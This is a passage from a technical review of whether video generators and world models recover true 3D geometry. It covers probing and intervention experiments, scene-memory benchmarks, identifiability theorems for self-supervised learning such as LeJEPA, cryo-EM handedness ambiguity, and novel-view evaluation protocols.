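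Larger models did not always do better. On a smaller set of CO3Dv2 videos, increasing WAN from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters cut the point error by 23%, but increasing CogVideoX from 2 to 5 billion raised it by about 2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference, because the larger WAN was trained on additional high-quality video.

Training on 3D tasks had mixed effects too. Aether is a version of CogVideoX trained on such tasks, mostly with large synthetic scenes. Its point error was 10% lower than CogVideoX's on DL3DV but 3% higher on CO3Dv2, which shows single objects.

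### How much of the geometry comes from the probe?

If a network's features record how far each patch shifted between two frames, a probe that compares the frames can calculate the patch's depth from that shift. A network that only moves patches would also need to represent these shifts, so a low probe error doesn't show that the network itself represents depth.

The comparison with DINOv2 addresses part of this problem. DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, so the probe has to do all the comparison between frames, and with the same training it did much worse than with WAN's features. Huang and colleagues also trained a full VGGT from scratch on the same videos. Its point error on DL3DV was 2.751 with the usual DINO features and 1.034 with frozen WAN features. WAN's features therefore supply something that even a deep network could not easily learn from this much data.

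However, the video networks also processed the frames between the four that the probe received, which DINOv2 could not use. V-JEPA also had this advantage and still scored well below WAN, so the extra frames are probably not the whole explanation. When Huang and colleagues halved the width of the probe, WAN's point error on DL3DV rose by 25%, so probe size matters, but the ranking of the four networks they retested stayed the same. They do not report testing the probe on an untrained copy of a video network or on the compressed video that enters it. Either test would have shown how much geometry the probe can recover without anything the network learned.

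Another weakness is the reference geometry, which Huang and colleagues produced by running VGGT on all the frames of each video. They used VGGT's output because it was more accurate than the annotations supplied with the collections, but VGGT also makes errors, for instance on paintings that look like holes. If WAN's features and VGGT both represented a mural of a corridor as a real corridor, the probe would score well despite predicting the wrong shape. Using laser scans as the reference would avoid this problem.

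### Changing the signal inside the network

A video generator might not use the depths that a probe can read from its features, just as RayZer's camera codes were readable but failed when moved to another scene. An *intervention* directly tests whether the generator uses those depths. The experimenter changes the features until the probe reads a different depth, lets the network finish the picture, and checks whether the picture's depth changes to match.

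*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) did this with an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures without depth information. The probe was *linear*, so it only took a weighted sum of the features at each position and could compute little geometry itself. Its average depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 when the network's weights were random. The probe could recover the layout of a hotel room at step 5 of 15, when the picture was still mostly noise. An ordinary depth network couldn't do this from the unfinished picture until step 11.

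For the intervention, they shifted the depth map of a generated picture by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. During the first three steps, they adjusted the features until the probe's output matched the shifted map. Over 1,855 trials, the median error between the shifted map and the depths in the finished picture was 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the intervention, so the features influence the picture's layout.

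This is weaker evidence for a 3D scene than it may seem. Shifting a depth map mostly moves an object across the picture, which a flat representation could also do. A better test is to move an object further away and see whether it shrinks. Chen and colleagues tried this on a few examples, and one object shrank, but they had already made it smaller in the depth map they imposed. They also compared the intervention with no change rather than with a random change of the same size.

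In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to make films of rolling, colliding and flying balls, so they knew every speed and force. They applied linear probes to Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, and also to the networks' input, a control that Huang and colleagues lacked. A probe on the clean compressed video at one moment explained only 7% to 12% of the variation in the strength of gravity between films, while a probe on the networks' features at the same moment explained 41% to 81%. The networks had therefore combined information from several frames.

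They then changed the features that encode a ball's direction. They chose films in which the ball would have rolled left and pushed the features towards "right" early in the generation. In all three models, this made the ball roll right more often than a written instruction did. The instruction worked in 30% of films for Wan and under 5% for the other two. Pushing the features towards "left" never made a ball roll right.

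But a ball's direction across the picture is two-dimensional, so a network that only moved patches of the image would need to represent it too. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer any of the other quantities. They also tested whether a probe trained on videos shot from above works on videos shot from the side, as it should if the features describe motion in space rather than across the picture. The change of viewpoint hurt the probe's performance more than any other change they tried, including a new background and a different object.

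Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalAlign*, intervened on camera motion in Wan2.2. They erased the features' changes over time, scrambled their order, replaced them with those of another video, or inserted features from a video with a matching camera path. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. The effect on the generated camera path, beyond that of the random changes, rose and then fell across both layers and denoising steps. A linear probe's accuracy followed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues call the decline "geometric state forgetting".

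Erasing or scrambling the features can only spoil a camera path, so these tests show that the features affect the path but not that they work as a camera pose. Inserting matching features comes closer to testing that, but Zhu and colleagues averaged all four effects into one score. They also compared each path with the one in a real film, although the model had received only a first frame and a text prompt, and many paths would fit those.

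Neither of these video studies changed the depth of a surface. A direct test would alter the features so that the post 5 m away reads as 10 m away, without changing the first frame. If the generator uses depth, moving the camera 1 m to the side should shift the post 5 mm in the image instead of 10 mm, and a second post 7 m away should now hide it where they overlap.

### Leaving a place and coming back

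Interactive world generators, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produce video while a user steers the camera. The user can test the model's behaviour without access to its features by walking away from a place and returning to see whether it has changed.

A generator can produce a similar picture when the camera returns to a place without remembering that place. For example, a generator that turned every location into the same white corridor would always look consistent. *R2M-Bench* (2026) therefore compares each pair of views of one place with other pairs of frames from the same video, and counts a return as evidence of memory only if its views match better than those other pairs.

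*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on four routes, with 15 cases for each. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the first and last frames and scored how well their geometry agreed, from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the generators.

| Generator | Turn away and back | Turn a full circle | Walk forward, then look back | See the same object from a new position |
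|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

How well HY-WorldPlay returns to an earlier view depends on the camera's route. The model searches its earlier frames for those that overlap with the new view. When the camera turns away and back, the model needs little more than those frames in reverse order, and it does this almost perfectly. When the camera turns a full circle, the last frames must join up with the first ones from the other side. This would happen automatically in a solid scene, but the model's score falls to 0.39.

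Low scores on the third route are harder to interpret. When the camera passes a statue and looks back, it shows the other side, which no earlier frame contained, so many versions would be consistent with those frames. The judge also had no correct picture to compare with. The fourth route is a fairer test of geometry, and Genie 3 did about as well on it as on the full circle.

A generator can also appear to have forgotten a place because its camera ended up pointing the wrong way. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) warns about this, and Si and colleagues give an example in which HY-WorldPlay's final picture best matched a view 24° earlier in the turn. Si and colleagues therefore ran a second test on six of the generators. They gave each one a real recording of a computer-made scene, had it generate only the last part of the route, and compared the result with the correct frame.

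In this test, the average relative error in depth, after correcting for scale, was 25% when the camera moved away from a seen view and returned to it, and 58% for new viewpoints. These figures depend on another network's depth estimates for each picture. Still, results were better for returns than for new viewpoints on all six standard measures, so the generators are better at reproducing a view than at predicting a new one.

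Most of the generators do use earlier frames. Si and colleagues repeated 48 of the cases with the whole recording and with only its last frame. Matrix-Game 3.5's depth error was 28% with the whole recording and 52% with only the last frame. Five of the six generators did better with the whole recording, while SANA-WM's depth error stayed at about 53%. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine generators and found that their images of a place got worse with each return to it.

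### Lines, shadows and matching points

A place can look familiar when the camera returns to it and still break the rules of projection. In a picture from a pinhole camera, straight edges stay straight, and edges that are parallel in the scene point towards a single vanishing point. Shadows are constrained too. The top of a post, the tip of its shadow and the lamp casting it lie on one line in space, so they also lie on one line in the picture. These lines, drawn for every post, must all meet at the lamp's position in the image plane, even if that position is outside the frame.

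Return tests hardly check these rules. Si and colleagues' geometry score includes vanishing directions, but combines them with layout, depth order and which objects hide others. The judge considers lighting only in a separate appearance score. A shadow could therefore point the wrong way in both frames without lowering either score much. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on the subject by Sarkar and colleagues, *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend! Generative Models Don't Know Projective Geometry... for Now*, but it is old for such a fast-moving field.

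If the scene is still, a point in one frame must lie on a particular line in the next, given by the fundamental matrix. In a more recent study, Zhu and colleagues found that matched points in Wan2.2's videos missed this line by 2.9 pixels on average. Some of this error would appear even in real films, because the measuring program has to estimate the cameras and the matches. After they trained selected layers to carry the same geometric information as a 3D network, the error fell to 2.1 pixels, with almost no change in image quality. Ordinary training had therefore not produced the most accurate geometry possible at about the same image quality.

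A small error of this kind still doesn't guarantee a solid scene, because the line fixes only part of a point's position. Where the point lies along the line depends on its depth, so if a wall drifted towards the camera from frame to frame, its points could slide along their lines without raising the error.

### Systems that store a 3D scene

Some world generators avoid the question by building an explicit 3D scene. World Labs' Marble, for example, outputs Gaussian blobs for viewing and a mesh for physics programs. The company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classifies Genie 3 and World Labs' own RTFM as "renderers", which it describes as producing frames without an explicit understanding of 3D structure. According to World Labs, buildings in such videos may look flawless from above but fall apart when a user drives among them. World Labs has a commercial interest in this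 contrast and gives no measurements. The probe results for WAN also show that the lack of an explicit scene doesn't settle what a renderer's features contain.

A stored scene always passes the return test, because the same blobs rendered from the same camera give the same picture. But the scene can still differ from the real place. If a user supplies one photograph of a house, the system will show the same guess about the back of the house on every visit. World Labs warns that generated geometry can look right while its surfaces pass through each other or its scale is wrong.

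The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) concludes that explicit memories, which store geometry, have better geometry but are harder to update than systems that keep old frames, which have poor geometric consistency. If someone opens a door, for instance, the stored points will keep showing it closed until the program finds and replaces them.

Many recent systems combine the two. In *L3G-World* (2026), Gaussian blobs carry compressed image features instead of colours, and a video generator turns the rendered features into a picture. *WorldCrafter* (2026) stores no explicit shape, but it compresses the earlier frames with an encoder already trained to relate several views of a scene.

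Matrix-Game 3.5 estimates the depth of each earlier frame, places pieces of the frame in 3D and projects them into the new view to guide the generator. When Si and colleagues supplied a real recording, Matrix-Game 3.5 had a depth error of 44% for new viewpoints, compared with 51% for Matrix-Game 3, which retrieves whole frames, but its images were less similar in content to the correct ones. When both models had to generate the whole route themselves, Matrix-Game 3.5 did worse on three of the four routes in the table, and far worse on two. Si and colleagues blame camera errors and the gradual decay of the video. A 3D memory might make such decay worse, because it would calculate its stored shapes from frames that are already wrong. Si and colleagues caution that one system cannot show whether explicit memory is better in general.

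Zhu and colleagues' measurements also show only a modest benefit from explicit memory. They measured how far each point appeared from its calculated position in other frames. The error averaged 8.4 pixels for Wan2.2, 7.8 for GEN3C and 7.1 for Voyager. GEN3C and Voyager guide a video generator with stored 3D points. Zhu and colleagues' own method, which stores nothing, averaged 6.5 pixels. They ran this comparison themselves, and GEN3C and Voyager had to build their stored points from the first frame alone, so the memory lacked most of what the camera later revealed.

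## When can it be proved that training recovers the true scene?

Each experiment on video generators covers a few networks and camera paths, but a theorem could cover every network that reaches the lowest possible loss, including ones nobody has trained yet. The projective ambiguity of uncalibrated photographs is a classical result of this kind, but it assumes matched points and pinhole cameras. A theorem about networks that learn from pictures alone has to assume much less.

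### Different variables behind the same pictures

Let z be a list of hidden variables that describe a scene, such as the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp. An unknown process g turns them into a picture, x = g(z), and a network f turns the picture into a code, f(x). The question is whether the code contains the hidden variables or only a scrambled version of them. The combined step from variables to code is h(z) = f(g(z)).

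The goal of nonlinear independent component analysis is to recover independent hidden variables when g may be any reversible function. In *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that this is impossible without further assumptions, because different sets of independent variables fit the same data.

The simplest example uses two Gaussian variables. Suppose the cup's position z₁ and the lamp's brightness z₂ are independent and follow bell curves, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint probability density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45° gives two new variables:

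u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. If they were the basic variables, and the imaging process rotated them back before applying g, each picture would appear as often as before, so no collection of separate pictures can show which pair is real. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference matters for control, because a controller that changes only u₁ or only u₂ both moves the object and changes the lighting.

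Other distributions don't solve the problem when g may be nonlinear. We can stretch each variable separately until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. The two new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each mixes the cup and the lamp.

Rotation is a mild kind of scrambling, because a weighted sum undoes it. A spiral scrambles z more severely by turning every point (z₁, z₂) by 180° times its distance from the origin. The distribution stays exactly Gaussian, but no weighted sum can recover z.

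Extra information can rule out some of the false variables:

- Change over time. If the cup moves only slightly between frames, a good code should also change slightly. Under the spiral, a step from distance 2 to distance 2.1 also turns the point by 18°, so a step of 0.1 becomes one of about 0.65.
- Known actions. A record of each push on the cup shows which changes in the pictures follow from it.
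- Interventions. Someone can dim the lamp and leave everything else alone.
- Restrictions on g. A pinhole camera has only 11 unknown numbers, far fewer than an arbitrary function.

### The LeJEPA theorem

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, learns to give related pictures similar codes, instead of reproducing pixels. It therefore has no photometric loss. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, also pushes the distribution of the codes towards a Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that this recovers the hidden variables under the following assumptions:

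1. The N variables in z are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. From one view to the next, every variable changes by the rule z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise. The correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all the variables.
3. Each picture determines z, and the network is flexible enough to undo g.
4. The code has exactly N numbers.

The objective is to minimise the average squared change in the code between views,

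L = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

while keeping h(z) Gaussian, with independent components of variance 1. Without this condition, the network could give every picture the same code and reach a loss of zero.

By the theorem, L is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and only codes of the form h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, reach this minimum, so a spiral code has a higher L.

The key step is to show that any nonlinear part of the code makes its values for successive views less alike. A code number with variance 1 has an average squared change of 2 − 2c, where c is its correlation between the two views, so a smaller change means a higher c. If ρ = 0.9, the linear code h = z has c = 0.9. The purely quadratic code h = (z² − 1)/√2 also has mean 0 and variance 1. For a given z, z′² averages ρ²z² + 1 − ρ² over the noise, so z′² − 1 averages ρ²(z² − 1), and the quadratic code has c = ρ² = 0.81. A purely cubic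 code has c = ρ³ = 0.729, and c keeps falling as the degree rises.

Parts of different degree don't correlate with each other across views, so their contributions simply add up. A code number with three quarters of its variance in linear terms and one quarter in quadratic terms has

c = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.8775

Its average squared change is 0.245, compared with 0.2 for the linear code. The best code is therefore linear. Its numbers must be uncorrelated with variance 1, so its weights form a rotation or reflection.

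This argument requires the hidden variables to be Gaussian, but it uses only the variances and correlations of the code. Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for all worlds in which the variables are independent, have the same distribution in both views, and change by a fixed rule plus independent noise. If every optimal code in such a world is linear, the variables must be Gaussian.

The reason is that training finds the most predictable function φ of each variable. For a variable that changes gradually, with noise strength K and probability density p, this function satisfies

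K(φ″ + (log p)′φ′) = −λφ

where λ is a positive constant. If φ(z) = z, the equation reduces to K(log p)′ = −λz, so log p is a constant minus λz²/2K, which is a Gaussian. For any other distribution, the best code bends the variable, although it still rises or falls steadily. An object that wanders evenly between two walls behaves similarly, though strictly speaking the walls break the noise rule. If its position runs from 0 to 1, the most predictable code is cos(πz). A step of 0.1 changes this code by 0.31 in the middle of the room but by only 0.05 next to a wall.

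The theorem requires more than Gaussian variables. Klindt and colleagues mention a process that flips the sign of z whenever z lies between −1 and 1. The process keeps z Gaussian but makes it jump, which a gradually changing variable cannot do. It breaks the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. If δ is the excess loss and ε measures how far the code's variances and correlations are from their required values, then for some rotation or reflection Q the average squared error satisfies

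E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

For the code above, δ = 0.245 − 0.2 = 0.045 and ε = 0, so D = 0.25, which equals the share of variance in quadratic terms. The bound is 0.31, and the true error is about 0.27. At ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss would allow D to be nine times as large, so when frames hardly differ, the excess loss must be much smaller to keep D the same.

### Tests of the theorem

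Klindt and colleagues first tested LeJEPA on simulated data that met the assumptions, using a network whose design matched the inverse of g. They measured R², the share of the variance in the true variables that a linear formula can predict from the code. R² stayed above 0.999 for 2 to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 variables it fell to 0.66, because each training step used only 256 examples, too few to estimate so many correlations. With 1,024 examples per step, it rose to 0.9994.

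They then used pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian rule with ρ = 0.99, R² was 0.95. When the angles came from recordings of a trained controller reaching for targets, recovery was much worse. With successive frames as the two views, R² was 0.71 for the shoulder and −0.03 for the wrist, which is no better than guessing the wrist's average angle. With frames eight steps apart, it rose to 0.80 and 0.78. In the recordings, successive frames were almost identical, the wrist spent most of its time near two positions, and the joints moved at different speeds. Several assumptions failed at once, so the test doesn't show which mattered most.

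Recovery can fail just because the variables change at different speeds. Suppose a slow variable has a correlation of 0.95 between views and a fast one has 0.85. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, so a two-number code correlates better between views if it stores the slow variable and its square instead of the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues saw this in simulations.

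If the code has fewer numbers than there are variables, it preserves some directions in z and loses the rest. Having more numbers than variables doesn't harm recovery. The true number of variables is usually unknown, but in their tests the team could estimate it from the correlations within the code.

Nobody knows the true variables behind ordinary photographs, so Klindt and colleagues tested how well linear probes could read nine labelled factors of variation from the codes of several networks. LeJEPA's average accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.589 for DINO trained on the same pictures and 0.656 for DINOv2, which had far more training data. We would expect this result if LeJEPA recovered more of the hidden variables, but probes can also read the nine labels well from a code that isn't a rotation of those variables.

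### Do real scenes meet the assumptions?

A camera that moves all the way around an object returns to its starting direction, but the values of a Gaussian variable lie on a line, which doesn't loop back. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to variables on curved surfaces. If the true directions are spread evenly over a sphere and training also spreads the codes evenly over a sphere, the best code is again a rotation or reflection of the true directions.

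A sphere gives a stronger guarantee than Gaussian variables do, because nonlinear codes lose more correlation between views. If the linear code has a correlation of 0.9, the best nonlinear alternative has 0.9³ = 0.729 on an ordinary sphere, compared with 0.81 for Gaussian variables.

Nicollier and colleagues tested this on pictures of a computer-generated rabbit seen from random directions. R² was 0.998 with codes on a sphere and 0.669 with Gaussian codes. But the Gaussian codes had only two numbers, and a linear formula with two inputs can explain at most two thirds of the variance in a direction's three equally variable coordinates, so 0.669 was about the best possible score. A fairer test used a simulated pair of particles whose state had 130 coordinates and lay on a product of two spheres. R² was 0.795 with Gaussian codes of 130 numbers and 0.967 with codes on a matching product of spheres.

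A matching shape doesn't guarantee that training will find the best code. For a robot arm with two joint angles, both of which wrap around, five of ten runs with the matching shape reached an R² of 0.996, and the other five averaged about 0.60. The failed runs also had a higher training loss, which could help identify them.

The third assumption fails when objects hide one another. If a ball rolls behind a box, every position behind the box gives the same picture, so no function of that picture can recover where the ball is. Earlier frames may help, but the theorem treats each view separately.

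Variables in real scenes also depend on one another. A cup on a tray moves when the tray moves, and two solid objects can't be in the same place. Klindt and colleagues leave dependent variables as an open question.

The theorem is also limited for 3D reconstruction because it recovers z but not g. In a video of one motionless room, only the camera's position and direction change. The shape of the room is the same in every frame, so it belongs to g, and even perfect recovery of z would give the camera's path, not a model of the room. If the training videos show many rooms, the shape of each room becomes part of z. The theorem still doesn't apply, because it requires all the variables to change at the same rate, and the room's shape stays fixed within a video while the camera moves.

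### Actions, individual variables and physical laws

Recovering a state doesn't show how it will respond to an action. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, studied hidden variables that follow

z′ = Az + Ba + noise

where a is a known action. Suppose z is one number and a robot always chooses a = −0.5z. The data then show only that z′ = (A − 0.5B)z plus noise. A = 0.9 with B = 0.4 gives the same factor of 0.7 as A = 1.0 with B = 0.6, although the two predict different results for any other action.

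They proved that training recovers the state, A and B, up to one common rotation or reflection, if two conditions hold. The actions must vary even when the state is the same, and the least predictable variable must still be more predictable than any nonlinear combination. In their simulations, the errors changed smoothly when the second condition stopped holding, so that condition is sufficient but probably not necessary.

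A little variation in the actions is enough to recover the true scene in theory, but may not be in practice. If the random part of each action has variance σ², a model can have an excess error of δ in training and δ/σ² on more varied actions. With σ = 0.1, the excess error is 100 times as large on the more varied actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a model exists but did not prove that training tends to find it. Their theorem assumes that each picture determines the state and that the dynamics are linear and Gaussian.

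Zheng and colleagues address the rotation that LeJEPA leaves undetermined. In a Gaussian world, we can't find this rotation from any statistic of the code, but we may be able to find it from the pictures. Suppose moving the cup changes one set of measurements and dimming the lamp changes another. Changing either of the mixed variables, u₁ or u₂, then changes both sets. Their method therefore looks for the rotation in which the variables affect the fewest measurements in total. They proved that this recovers each variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of measurements and their effects don't cancel by coincidence.

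Raw pixels often fail the first of these conditions. A variable counts as affecting a pixel if it changes that pixel in any appreciable share of scenes. Moving the camera in any direction changes nearly every pixel, and the position of an object that may appear anywhere in the frame also counts as affecting nearly every pixel. The method would need other measurements to distinguish such variables.

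Even perfect knowledge of the state over time may not determine the law that governs it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. A pull that weakens with the square of the distance and a spring-like pull that grows with distance can both produce exactly this orbit, so recording it for longer doesn't help. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 distinguishes the two laws, because the first gives an initial acceleration of 1/4 and the second gives 2. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances from the centre differ by about 0.14.

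For a broad class of systems, Yuan and Liu show that the true law can be recovered to any accuracy if and only if some permitted experiment distinguishes every pair of candidate laws. Recovery can still take a lot of experimentation. If the law may be any function that doesn't change too abruptly, and the state consists of a position and velocity in the plane, halving the squared error takes about 16 times as much experimentation.

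Current systems predict poorly even on simple tasks. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which adds actions to the LeJEPA recipe. They compared the code each system predicted several steps ahead with the code of the picture that actually followed. On a simulated cart that must swing up and balance a pole, all three systems' predictions from pixels departed from the real motion within 0.6 seconds. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still control the simulated machines well, so success at a task did not require accurate prediction. Probes recovered positions from the codes more accurately than speeds, which a single picture doesn't show.

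### Single views from unknown directions

LeJEPA's theorem allows almost any imaging process but needs pairs of related views. Cryo-electron microscopy has the opposite situation. Microscopists freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice, each facing an unknown direction, and take one faint picture of each copy. The pictures form no sequence, but the imaging process is well understood. The electron beams are parallel and pass through the molecule, so, apart from blur and noise, each pixel adds up the molecule's density V along a line:

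I(x, y) = ∫ V(Rᵀ(x, y, z)) dz

Here z is depth along the beam and R is the unknown rotation of that copy.

Comparing the pictures gives information about their relative viewing directions. The Fourier transform of each picture is a flat slice through the centre of the molecule's 3D Fourier transform. Any two slices meet in a line, so the transforms of two pictures have the same values along it. Finding that line still leaves the angle between the slices undetermined, because they can turn about it. A third picture normally fixes the angles, but it doesn't distinguish the molecule from its mirror image, as with photographs taken under parallel rays.

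The molecule's overall rotation and its handedness remain ambiguous however many pictures there are. The overall rotation is only a convention. For the handedness, let J be the matrix that reverses the sign of depth. If we replace the molecule V(r) by its mirror image V(Jr) and every rotation R by JRJ, each integral runs along the same line in the opposite direction and gives the same sum. No part of the molecule hides another, so a program that only matches the pictures reaches the same loss with either handedness.

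A molecule and its mirror image can be different substances, so the handedness of a reconstruction can be right or wrong. If the reconstruction is sharp enough, biologists can check its alpha helices, the common spirals in natural proteins, which are almost always right-handed. They can also tilt the sample by a known angle and photograph the same copies again. In the mirrored solution, the copies would have to turn in the opposite direction, so knowing which way the sample turned determines the correct handedness.

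## What evidence separates a faithful model from an arbitrary one?

Tilting a frozen sample reveals a molecule's handedness because the molecule and its mirror image would produce different pictures after the tilt. More generally, an observation separates two models only if they predict different results for it.

### A wall and its rival

Suppose a striped wall stands 4 m from a photographer, who takes a picture every 10 cm along a line parallel to it. In a rival model, an opaque sheet stands only 3 m from the cameras, and each point on it has, for each camera, the colour that camera recorded in that direction. Both models match every training photograph. For directions between two cameras, the rival blends their colours, and beyond the end of the row it reuses the colours for the last camera. If the stripes have soft edges and repeat every 20 cm, and the lens is 50 mm, the two models predict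 the following:

| Observation | True wall | Rival sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph from halfway between two training cameras | Stripes at full contrast | The same stripes with 13% less contrast |
| Photograph from 1 m beyond the end of the row | Stripes shifted by 12.5 mm in the image | Stripes shifted by 16.7 mm |
| Laser scan | Surface at 4 m | Surface at 3 m |
| New lamp 50 cm in front of the wall | The stripes get brighter | No change, because the sheet hides the lamp |
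| Touch | A hand meets the surface after 4 m | A hand meets the surface after 3 m |

The nearby photograph hardly separates the two models. If the stripes run from black to white, the rival scores about 26.5 dB on it, even though every depth in the model is wrong by a metre. *Mind the Gap* reports an average of 27.2 dB for ordinary Gaussian splatting on the usual held-out views of ten real scenes. On the photograph from 1 m beyond the row, the rival scores only about 4 dB, less than a plain grey picture would.

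Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model is faithful when fewer wrong models would pass it. If 95% of faithful models and 90% of wrong ones would pass, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is faithful by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If only 5% of wrong models would pass, it multiplies the odds by 19.

A photograph also rules out only one colouring of the sheet. Anyone who has seen the distant photograph can recolour the sheet so that it fits all the pictures again. A laser scan rules out the sheet whatever its colours.

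The lamp test can separate the models only if someone adds a rule for how the surfaces reflect light. A radiance field stores the light that leaves each point, but not the surface colors and lamps that produced it, so on its own it can't predict how the scene would look under a new lamp.

### Test paths away from the training cameras

The usual test holds out every eighth photograph in a sequence, so nearly every test camera has training cameras on both sides. *Nerfbusters* (Warburg, Weber and colleagues, 2023) measured how close these cameras are. On average, the nearest training camera pointed only 2.1° away from the test camera in LLFF and 10.5° away in MipNeRF-360, a standard collection of indoor and outdoor scenes.

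Their own benchmark has 12 scenes, each filmed twice with a phone along different paths, once for training and once for testing. The viewing directions in the two videos differ by 28.5° on average. Nerfacto, a widely used variant of NeRF, scored 17.0 dB on the test path. A model trained on both videos scored 26.0 dB, but it had already seen the test images, so the 9 dB difference overstates how much changing the path lowers the score.

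Warburg and colleagues scored only the parts of the test pictures that a training camera had also seen, so unseen regions don't explain the low score. The shapes were also poor. Only 25% of the scored pixels had a surface orientation within 30° of that in the reference model, which was trained on both videos.

A penalty on density outside every training camera's view raised the score to 17.8 dB. Adding a network that had learned what small pieces of surface usually look like raised it to 18.0 dB and reduced the average error in orientation from 57.7° to 54.8°. But the network also deleted material, which reduced the share of pixels left to score from 85% to 63%. Warburg and colleagues report this share alongside the scores because a method can improve its average by removing the parts it gets wrong.

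*Mind the Gap* tests whether pictures far from the training cameras are simply harder to render, whatever the shape. It trains each method twice on the same number of photographs, once holding out every eighth photograph and once holding out a continuous sector of the ring of cameras. The nearest training camera is 3.7° away on average in the first case and 15.2° in the second. Thirty-one photographs happened to be held out in both cases. Even on these, the score was 5.8 dB lower when the neighbouring photographs were also held out, meaning the squared error was nearly four times as large.

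The paper also reports results for nine of the scenes rendered with directional colour switched off. On average, 62% of the gap between the two tests remained, which suggests that many blobs were in the wrong place. In three scenes, directional colour made the pictures from the missing sector worse. According to the paper, the effects of misplaced blobs and directional colour are hard to separate because colours can compensate for a wrong shape. Surfaces that only the missing cameras saw may also add to the gap. A fast NeRF variant called Instant-NGP had a gap of 3.7 dB on the same scenes, so blobs are not the only cause.

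The choice of test can change which method looks better. In a garden scene, the variant Mip-Splatting scored 0.07 dB higher than ordinary splatting on the usual test but 0.52 dB lower in the missing sector. In a scene with a bicycle, it scored 0.15 dB higher on the usual test and 0.22 dB lower in the missing sector. Both reversals persisted across training runs with different seeds, but those in the other real scenes did not.

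### Moving scenes with a hidden second camera

A single camera never sees a moving scene from two positions at the same instant, so the size and distance of a moving object are undetermined. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Monocular Dynamic View Synthesis*, found that the standard benchmarks for this problem had supplied the missing views. In 22 of the 23 multi-camera sequences that earlier papers had used for scoring, the supposedly single-camera video jumped between cameras, typically alternating frames from the left and right cameras of a pair. In the remaining sequence, the scene hardly moved.

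Gao and colleagues measured this advantage by how fast the camera circles its subject. A person walking at 1 m per second around an object 3 m away covers about 20° per second. Some benchmark videos reached about 200° per second. At the same distance, the camera would have to move at 10.5 m per second, roughly the average speed of a record 100 m sprint.

They then retrained four methods using only the left camera. Image scores, again measured only in regions the training video showed, fell by 1 to 2 dB. On new phone videos with more complex motion, the scores fell another 4 to 5 dB. The new videos differ in several ways, including how far the test cameras are from the training camera, so the second drop has no single cause.

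Image scores also missed errors in motion. Gao and colleagues marked points such as a fingertip in several frames and checked whether the model moved each point to the right place. In one example, a method called Nerfies rendered a good picture but put many of the points in the wrong places. Nerfies placed 76% of points correctly on the older videos and 45% on the new ones. The model with the best image score on both sets provided no way to follow a point from frame to frame, so Gao and colleagues could not test it this way.

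### Recent protocols

Newer benchmarks describe their test cameras more carefully. *VGGT-Diff* (2026) records separately whether a test camera lies between the training cameras on the path and how far its pose is from theirs, because a camera can be beyond the end of the path and still close to a training view. Its pool has 5,549 test views between training cameras and 638 beyond them, so a plain average over the pool would give the views in between about 90% of the weight.

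There is often no correct image to compare against when a model renders a view far from the input cameras. *SpaRV* (2026) can score such views on computer-generated rooms, but compares them only by eye on a set of real scenes. *WildCity* (2026) renders city streets from 1, 3 and 5 m to the side of the recorded path and shows the results next to the view from the path. Every method's images got worse farther from the path.

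A distant view may also show things that no training camera saw. *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn* (2025) points out that rendering such views partly means guessing the rest of the scene. A model could faithfully represent everything in its photographs and still score badly because it guessed the rest wrong.

Some tests are more lenient than they look, because the program may adjust the test camera. *Kosmo-GFM* (2026) moves most test cameras in twenty small steps to improve the match with the test photograph, and states that its scores don't measure performance at fixed camera poses. If the model has put a camera or a surface slightly out of place, this adjustment can hide the error.

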